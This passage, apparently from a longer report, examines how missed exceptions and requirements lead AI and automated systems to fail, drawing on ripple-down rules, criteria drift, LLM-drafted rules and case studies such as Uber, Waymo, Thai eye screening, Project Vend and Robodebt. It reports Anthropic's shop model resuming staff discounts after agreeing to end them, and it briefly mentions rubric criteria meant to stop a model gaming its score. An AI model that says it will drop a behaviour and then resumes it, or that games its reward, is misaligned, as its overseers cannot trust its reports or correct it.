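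The researchers have a financial interest in this result. Members of their group founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the software, and Compton discloses a small shareholding. They would find it hard to exaggerate the number of rules, but the editing rate includes only the mistakes that pathologists noticed. According to company material cited in the appendix, customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without a person validating them. A mistake in one of those reports leads to a correction only if somebody finds it later.

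In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011) used a company's logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and that they added them quickly no matter how large or old the rule base was. One rule base in the appendix grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours on it in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

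These logs are good evidence that a list made before launch would have been incomplete or become outdated. They don't show that such a list would have been useless, because there was no comparison laboratory that interviewed its pathologists first. According to the appendix, in all but one of the industrial applications its author knew of, a key person had used the method before. People who know the method evidently like it, but few others have adopted it.

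The method has also worked on invoices. In *An Incremental Knowledge Acquisition Method for Improving Duplicate Invoices Detection*, Vayssiere, Compton and colleagues (2009) tested it on real invoices that auditors had already searched for duplicates. Traditional detection had a false-positive rate of 92%, high enough to discourage clerks from using it. Rules that took account of the goods and the firm's history with the supplier cut the rate to 18.66%. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the false-positive rate doesn't show how many real duplicates the rules missed.

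*Paul Compton's home page* describes this as a "wrapper" around another system, whose answer stands unless a ripple-down rule overrides it. That system can be a trained model, so the invoice firm could correct its model's mistakes without retraining it each time.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect in people judging the output of language models. Nine practitioners used a tool that turns criteria into automatic checks. Their task was to judge how well a model had extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift.

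Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

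Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their evidence supports this better for edge cases than for exceptions. The participants had up to 40 minutes on a task the researchers had chosen, so they had no settled practice about hashtags to recall. The invoice clerks did have a practice to recall, because they had been paying surcharges for years before anyone proposed a system.

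People may also change their criteria for the worse. Someone who accepts "most" in place of "all" may have realised what matters, or may have got used to what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs, and asks whether this was real drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study instead twice failed an output they thought acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. A firm should therefore ask for a reason whenever someone relaxes a criterion, and regrade the earlier outputs if it accepts the change.

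People revise more when they can see the effects. In an ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's answers with automatic ratings based on the experts' own criteria. They made the criteria more descriptive, but only through minor edits, because they couldn't test a change and immediately see the new ratings.

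Other researchers have tried to automate the revision. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) added criteria during a model's training as comparisons between responses exposed new errors. Some of these criteria were meant to stop the model from gaming its score. Automation can't supply people's preferences, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used a model, without human labels, to clarify the criteria on which five model judges disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people didn't increase.

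### Rules that language models draft

In ripple-down rules, the expert builds each rule from a menu of features. In several systems from 2026, the expert instead explains the mistake in a sentence, and a language model writes the rule. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, used this approach for rules that find personal information in court decisions. Their rule for quantities kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03. They wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules, and the model revised them in 92 seconds. The score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. The other two types gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, while a type that nobody had commented on lost 2.7. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so the small changes may be due to chance.

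The same project shows why each revision needs to be checked. Types with a regular format, such as dates, scored 74.2 when the model wrote all the rules in one attempt. When the model revised the rules repeatedly, the score fell to 63.2 because it fitted them to the failures it had seen. When the software kept only revisions that also worked on separate cases, the score reached 83.5.

A correction can seriously damage performance on related cases, as Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. Their system answers questions about cancer trials. They simulated expert corrections on 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, which the system turned into reusable programs. Its score on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one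 class of drugs, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring class.

Ripple-down rules might not have prevented this, because they store only cases that prompted a correction, and the system had been answering those 17 questions perfectly. A firm should therefore also keep cases that the system has always handled correctly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a suitable routine for rules based on legislation, in which experts write ordinary and unusual test cases and developers rerun all of them whenever a rule changes.

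*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the wrapper idea to agents, using invoice processing as its example. An expert describes a correction, a model drafts the rule, the software tests its effect on other cases, and the expert approves it. The researchers present their invoice software as proof that the framework is operational, not that it reduces mistakes. A second model checks decisions against the written rules and reports a violation only if three separate runs agree. This check can't reveal an unwritten exception, because the rules it uses omit that exception.

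The user of a coding agent is often the expert. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections into stored rules, with their conditions and exceptions, and applies them to later tasks unless the user's current instructions differ. Like all systems that learn from corrections, it can't learn from mistakes that go uncorrected.

### Errors that a later correction can't undo

Learning from mistakes works well when somebody notices them and can correct them. If the invoice system rejects a haulier's invoice, the haulier complains and the firm pays a week late. But if the system pays a fraudster, the firm may never get the money back. A hospital can correct a rule that wrongly sent a pneumonia patient home, but by then the patient may have died.

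Reviewers may also miss the mistake. A pathologist reading a comment beside the test results has everything she needs to judge it. But a clerk who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may stop looking closely, and a re-sent invoice looks ordinary. The reviewer may also not know the exception, especially if the firm has used the system to replace the clerks who knew it.

The system could flag a case for human help when it is beyond the system's competence. Compton and colleagues wanted a system under development to prompt for new knowledge in such cases, and a mature system to warn occasionally that someone should check its output. Like any form of escalation, these warnings would miss exceptions that resemble ordinary cases.

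Collecting exceptions during use can also harm people before the system is corrected. Most of these errors affect people with unusual circumstances. A patient in a clinical trial agrees to the risk and can withdraw, but a benefits claimant whose payments stop because the system lacks an exception has not agreed to any risk, and the correction will mainly help later claimants. An organisation may choose to risk its own money to learn from mistakes, but it has less right to risk other people's health or income.

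### Whether late fixes cost many times more

The best-known argument for collecting exceptions before launch is that mistakes in the requirements cost far more to fix late in a project. This argument rests largely on Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. One of his charts shows the cost rising 40-fold by acceptance testing, and another shows a 100-fold rise on larger projects before delivery. Boehm also had data suggesting that the cost rises much less on small projects, but people repeat that less often.

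Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time in minutes. For mistakes introduced in the requirements, the times were:

| Stage at which developers fixed the mistake | Median time | Time exceeded by one fix in ten |
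|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Integration testing | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System testing | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The times varied so much that the differences between stages were not statistically significant. Late fixes may still have taken two or three times as long, but nothing in the data is close to a 40-fold or 100-fold rise.

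All the teams in the study used a process designed to remove mistakes early, and two of the researchers work for an employer that promotes it. The data end before delivery and don't include how serious each mistake was. Menzies and colleagues therefore claim only that the rise in cost is not universal.

That is enough to rule out 100 as a general multiplier, but it doesn't settle when to look for exceptions. Both sides of the dispute measured the work of repairing software and left out the harm done before the repair. A developer can add a check on bank details in an afternoon, whether or not the firm has already lost $100,000. The amount of repair work also depends on how the exception enters the system. Changing a rule in code may take minutes, but if the exception is missing from the labels, the firm could have to relabel thousands of invoices and retrain the model.

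### Deciding which exceptions to look for first

Let h be the harm from one error, d the chance that somebody detects it, and k the cost of correcting the system afterwards. Suppose that the system gets every case of one exception wrong until somebody detects an error and that each error has the same independent chance of detection. If N is the average number of errors up to and including the detected one, then

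N = 1 + (1 − d)N, so N = 1/d

The 1 is the first error. With probability 1 − d nobody detects it, and the wait starts again. Leaving the exception until somebody notices it therefore costs on average

W = h/d + k

Let e be the cost of searching in advance and s the chance that the search finds the exception. The search is worthwhile if

e < s × W

With invented detection rates and $100 for each correction, the costs for the invoice firm are:

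| Error | Harm per error | Chance of detection | Average errors until detection | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a valid fuel surcharge | $10 | 50% | 2 | $120 |
| Pays a surcharge to the fixed-price haulier | $10 | 1% | 100 | $1,100 |
| Pays a re-sent invoice | $400 | 5% | 20 | $8,100 |
| Pays a fraudster's bank account | $100,000 | 90% | 1.1 | $111,200 |

If a search costs $300 per exception and succeeds half the time, the firm should look for an exception in advance when waiting would cost more than $600. Every exception except valid surcharges meets that condition. The two surcharge errors do the same harm each time they occur, but a haulier complains when the firm rejects its invoice and probably says nothing when the firm overpays. If correcting the system required $5,000 of relabelling and retraining, the firm should look for all four exceptions in advance.

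The firm can't fill in this table for an exception it hasn't discovered, but it can estimate the figures for a type of mistake. Wrongly rejected invoices usually cause complaints, and wrongly paid ones usually don't. The analyst should therefore spend most of the interviews asking when clerks refuse to pay an invoice that matches its order, and rely more on complaints to find out when they pay one that doesn't match.

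When a reviewer catches an error before anyone acts on it, that error does no harm, so the cost of waiting falls to h(1/d − 1) + k. If a pathologist reads every report and spots 95% of wrong comments, each missing exception leads to only about 0.05 harmful reports on average before she corrects it. This largely explains why ripple-down rules suited laboratories. At the invoice firm, a reviewer who caught 90% of fraudulent accounts before payment would cut the cost of waiting from $111,200 to about $11,200, which is still far more than the cost of an interview.

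The formula measures all harm in money and doesn't account for who suffers it. If a mistake could injure someone or take away their income, a low expected cost is not enough reason to wait.

### Silent trials and staged release

The firm can also run a silent trial, in which the system records an answer for every new invoice while the clerks, who don't see its answers, do the job as usual. The analyst then asks the clerks about cases where their decisions differed from the system's, while they still remember them. He can also arrange to log things that are missing from old payment records because the firm doesn't normally record them, such as a payment held until a supplier confirms its bank details.

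A trial has to last long enough to include the costly cases. With 10,000 invoices a month, a one-month trial has a 63% chance of including a change of bank details, and a three-month trial has a 95% chance. Neither would reveal an exception that arises only at the end of the financial year.

A silent trial of the pneumonia model would reveal the problem if the team compared the model's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, because the model would recommend sending home patients with asthma whom the doctors were treating urgently. Comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients would leave the same blind spot as the original data.

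After a silent trial, a staged release gives the system real decisions a few at a time:

| Stage | What the system does | What the clerks do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Records an answer for every invoice | Decide every invoice without seeing the answers |
| Full review | Proposes decisions on invoices under $500 | Check each one before payment |
| Partial review | Decides invoices under $500 | Check one in ten, and every new bank account |
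| Wider use | Decides most invoices | Check a sample, and every new bank account |

Starting with a small release reduces the number of mistakes if they are found after a fixed delay, but not if each mistake has a fixed chance of being found. If a quarterly audit would find the overpayments to the fixed-price haulier, the system makes 120 of them in that time when it handles all the firm's invoices and about six when it handles 5%. If each overpayment instead has a 1% chance of detection, the system makes 100 of them on average before anyone notices, whichever share it handles. At 5%, this takes 50 months instead of two and a half.

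The early stages therefore need fewer cases, along with either closer review or a smaller possible loss from each mistake. In this plan, the $500 limit reduces the possible loss, and checking before payment raises the chance of catching a mistake. The firm also has to keep clerks who know the exceptions until the system has completed every stage.

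## Deployment failures traced to missed requirements

After a system fails in public, people often say that its builders should have asked someone who does the job. Six well-documented failures let us check how often that is true. The relevant questions for each are which requirement the system missed, whether practitioners already knew it, where it got lost, what harm followed, and whether elicitation would have caught it.

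### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This appears to be a clear case of a missing requirement.

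The full investigation, published as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated explanation. The software predicted where a road user would go from their type and past movement. It typically expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. It had no set expectation for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that one would cross, provided it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian while it tracked them. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at all, and whenever it changed her classification it ignored her earlier positions:

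| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
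| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

A rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have helped by itself, because the software had not identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions might have helped, and Uber made that change after the crash. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 140 feet to stop within the software's braking limits, and it was about 160 feet away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

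Uber's staff knew that people crossed the road between junctions on the route. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way. Operator training covered these crossings, but the software's path predictions did not account for them.

An analyst who asked an operator about surprises on the route would probably have heard about these pedestrians. If the engineers had responded only by adding the rule about pedestrians, the car would still have hit Herzberg. They would probably have noticed the changing classifications if they had tested the car with a person pushing a bicycle across the road.

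Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard if doing so could only soften a collision. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations.

The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

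### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around it, crossing in front of the bus near students who were getting off and then passing its extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation.

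In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars were designed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

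Any school bus driver could have told Waymo whether stopping for a bus or making way for it takes priority when both rules apply. But an interviewer would have had to ask about the two rules together, because people tend to describe them separately. A search for unsafe commands, as in system-theoretic process analysis, would have been more likely to reveal the conflict, because the analyst has to consider when "go" would be dangerous. Waymo would also have needed to rerun a test of that case on every release, since the earlier software had not behaved this way.

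Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025, but violations continued, and one had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had escalated a doubtful case, as the invoice firm's system should, but the person gave the wrong answer. Better video, a second opinion or a rule that the car stays stopped whenever a stop arm is visible might have prevented the violation, but more elicitation would not have.

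In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo replied it had received no school bus citation since March. Both statements can be true if the later violations happened mainly in the winter.

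These violations were rare, at about one for every 1.2 million miles. The 12 citations in the recall report cover about seven weeks, when Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. People also break this rule, and in the Austin incident five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

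Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This rate doesn't show how well the cars handle school buses, because it leaves out any violation that doesn't cause a crash. The invoice system's 95% accuracy had the same weakness. Cars that crash much less often than human drivers can still have a fault that needs fixing before it injures a child.

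### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software and began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

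The problem recurred in the autumn, when three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on November 11, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo responded that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other states. It then filed another recall. It was still working on the remedy on November 23, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

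Interviews with road workers and experienced drivers could have helped Waymo write test cases for knowledge that is less obvious than the rule against entering closed lanes and less likely to be in a manual. For example, drivers treat a row of cones as a barrier even when the gaps are wide enough for a car, and they have some sense of when a hazard ahead is bad enough to justify swerving towards a work crew. These tests would have helped most where the cars weighed hazards wrongly. Where a car failed to recognise the work zone at all, the problem was perception, and a clearer rule would have made little difference.

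California's regulator also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on November 6, when highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that a crew could clear debris. A Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and rejoined the line after officers closed the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. This requirement was also in writing, as the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers not to pass the patrol vehicle during such traffic breaks. According to the DMV, a company must verify that its cars can respond to road situations in compliance with the state's vehicle code to get a permit for public use.

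Another November recall looks more like an unwritten edge case. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment will usually assume the officer is still there. Few people would think to mention this in an interview, but a team working through guide words would probably find it by pairing "no" with "see the officer".

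### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

The strongest case for asking practitioners comes from an accurate model that Google trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In Thailand, nurses took these photographs and sent them to specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result that the model could give in minutes.

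Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a deep learning system to grade eye photographs (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because of poor quality. Pupils need to be wide for a good photograph, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and an outage at one clinic cut the number of patients it could screen that day from 200 to 100.

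Google's engineers had good reason to reject unclear images, since a wrong result could lead to a patient losing their sight. But under the trial's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. In the escalation formula, p × c > r, the engineers had treated the review cost r as small. The nurses knew that a referral could mean a long journey and lost wages, so some discouraged patients from joining the trial.

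Every nurse knew that the system would have to work in a bright room, over a poor connection, with patients who couldn't easily travel, but its design didn't include this requirement. A day or two in a few clinics would very likely have revealed it. The harm that Beede and colleagues documented was mostly delay, wasted effort and needless referrals, not missed disease.

After hearing from the nurses, the team changed the procedure so that specialists would review a rejected image together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This lowered r without making the model grade images it had rejected. The wider trial also confirmed that accuracy had not been the main difficulty. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) analysed results for 7,651 patients.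 The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images.

### Anthropic's shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, with instructions to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. Workers from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the results.

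The shop lost money, largely through mistakes that few shopkeepers would make. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. It charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a nearby fridge. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers.

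These mistakes are poor evidence that the model lacked unwritten knowledge. Any book on retailing explains that a shop has to charge more than it pays for its goods, and the model could surely have explained it too. An employee pointed out the problem with the staff discount, and the model agreed and said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. An interview with a shopkeeper would have produced the same advice, and the model might not have followed it. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

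Procedures seem to have worked better than advice. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better records of item costs and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. A shopkeeper could have suggested such checks at the start, so elicitation might have helped if the builders had enforced what they learned. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

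The newer models still missed some exceptions. One was ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The law is written down, but few shopkeepers would have thought to mention it in an interview.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system, without machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When people didn't provide other evidence, the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights.

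Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. The system spreads the year's A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, treats the resulting A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, and calculates a debt.

This was a common exception, since many people who claim benefits have irregular earnings. Compliance officers had previously been able to check payslips or ask employers, and some objected to the new system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), in its *Report*, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials still went ahead with the scheme, which promised large savings.

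The harm was far greater than in most machine-learning failures. In approving a settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

The people in charge already had the information and chose not to act on it, so interviewing more compliance officers would not have prevented any of this. The scheme also shows that a written rule can mishandle an exception as badly as a trained model, and repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

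### How far missed requirements explain these failures

Only the Thai clinics case involved an exception that practitioners knew, that nobody had written down, and that a short visit would have revealed. Tempe comes close, but the knowledge was already in a training course. In most of the other cases, the main rule was in a law, a handbook or a business textbook, and the failure came later, when the builders had to make the system recognise the situation, choose between rules or follow its instructions.

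Four kinds of cause are easy to confuse in these reports. One way to separate them is to ask what would still have gone wrong if someone had fixed the others:

- A missed requirement remains a problem even if the system sees everything correctly. A car with perfect cameras would still need to know whether making way for a bus matters more than staying stopped.
- A perception error remains even if the specification is complete. Waymo's rules could forbid every closed lane, but a car that doesn't recognise the closure will still drive in.
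- Poor oversight allows an error to do harm that someone should have prevented. The distracted operator in Tempe and the mistaken remote assistant in Austin are examples.
- Commercial or political pressure leads people to accept a risk they know about. Robodebt is the clearest case here. Pressure is hard to establish elsewhere, because a company that launches early rarely records that it did so against its better judgement.

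Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame would be misleading. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, and correct path prediction might have too. If either would have been enough, each failure was 100% responsible, and the shares total more than 100%. It makes more sense to ask which safeguards were easy to put in place and likely to work. Asking operators about unusual pedestrians would have taken very little effort, though it was less certain to work than leaving Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

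Hindsight makes elicitation seem easier than it was. Once people know that a car drove around a school bus, the question about conflicting rules seems obvious, but Waymo's engineers would have had to pick that conflict out of thousands of possible ones. A fairer test is whether an ordinary interviewer who didn't know the outcome would have asked a question that revealed the problem. The Thai clinics pass that test easily and Tempe probably does, but the school bus conflict probably doesn't.

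Public incidents are also a biased sample. Investigators look for broken laws and official rules, so their reports will tend to feature written requirements. A system that overpays one haulier for years never attracts an investigation. Successful elicitation leaves no accident to report, as when researchers found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data and kept the neural networks away from patients. These six cases therefore don't show how common missed exceptions are, and may well understate their frequency.

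### Interviews and surveys about failed projects

Studies of many projects avoid some of that bias, but they identify causes less precisely. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. Their most common explanation for failure was that an organisation's leaders had misunderstood the problem or failed to communicate it. In one example, leaders ask for a model that sets a product's price. They want the price that makes the most profit, but the engineers build a model that finds the price that sells the most items.

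Misunderstanding the purpose of the whole system is a missed requirement that a conversation before training could have corrected, but it is a much larger mistake than missing an exception. The people RAND interviewed also named poor data, weak infrastructure, a preference for fashionable technology, and problems too hard for AI. Most of the interviewees were not managers, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have led the interviewees to put more of the blame on leaders. RAND's report is often cited for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND took that figure from other people's estimates.

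A more famous number came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and news coverage often turned this into a claim that 95% of pilot projects had failed. The report's own figures don't support that version:

| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it into successful use |
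|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is the share of organisations that had not put a task-specific tool into successful use, and most of them had never piloted one. Of the 20% of organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5/20). Among those that piloted general-purpose chatbots, four in five succeeded (40/50).

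The underlying data are also weak. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They counted a project as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is partly a matter of opinion. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a Wharton School survey of about 800 business leaders, found that roughly three-quarters saw a positive return. That figure could be too high, since leaders may overrate projects they approved, but the two results are too far apart for either to give a reliable failure rate.

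*The GenAI Divide* offers an explanation for failed deployments based on interviewees' complaints that tools didn't remember corrections or adapt to how their organisation worked. This fits the evidence that general-purpose models lack local knowledge. But Project NANDA, which published the report, develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need systems that learn. The complaints are also at least as good a reason to collect corrections during use as to interview people before launch.

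None of this evidence can establish how much advance elicitation reduces failure. No controlled study appears to have compared AI projects that collected exceptions before training with similar ones that did not. The experiments on interview methods measure how much information people provide, and the tests on prompts measure how models behave when researchers remove a requirement they already know. Neither follows a project from the interview to its results after deployment. Comparing existing projects would not isolate the effect of elicitation either, because an organisation careful enough to interview its staff is probably also careful about testing and oversight.

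A proper trial would be expensive but not impossible. Suppose that 40% of projects without advance elicitation suffer a serious failure from a missed exception, and that elicitation halves the rate to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about this many projects in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

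That makes about 160 projects, assigned at random and followed long enough for rare cases to turn up. Researchers could run a smaller trial by giving several teams the same job, letting only half interview the staff, and testing all the finished systems on exceptions that other experienced workers had listed separately. This would measure how many exceptions each system handled correctly, but not how much harm the missed ones would eventually cause.
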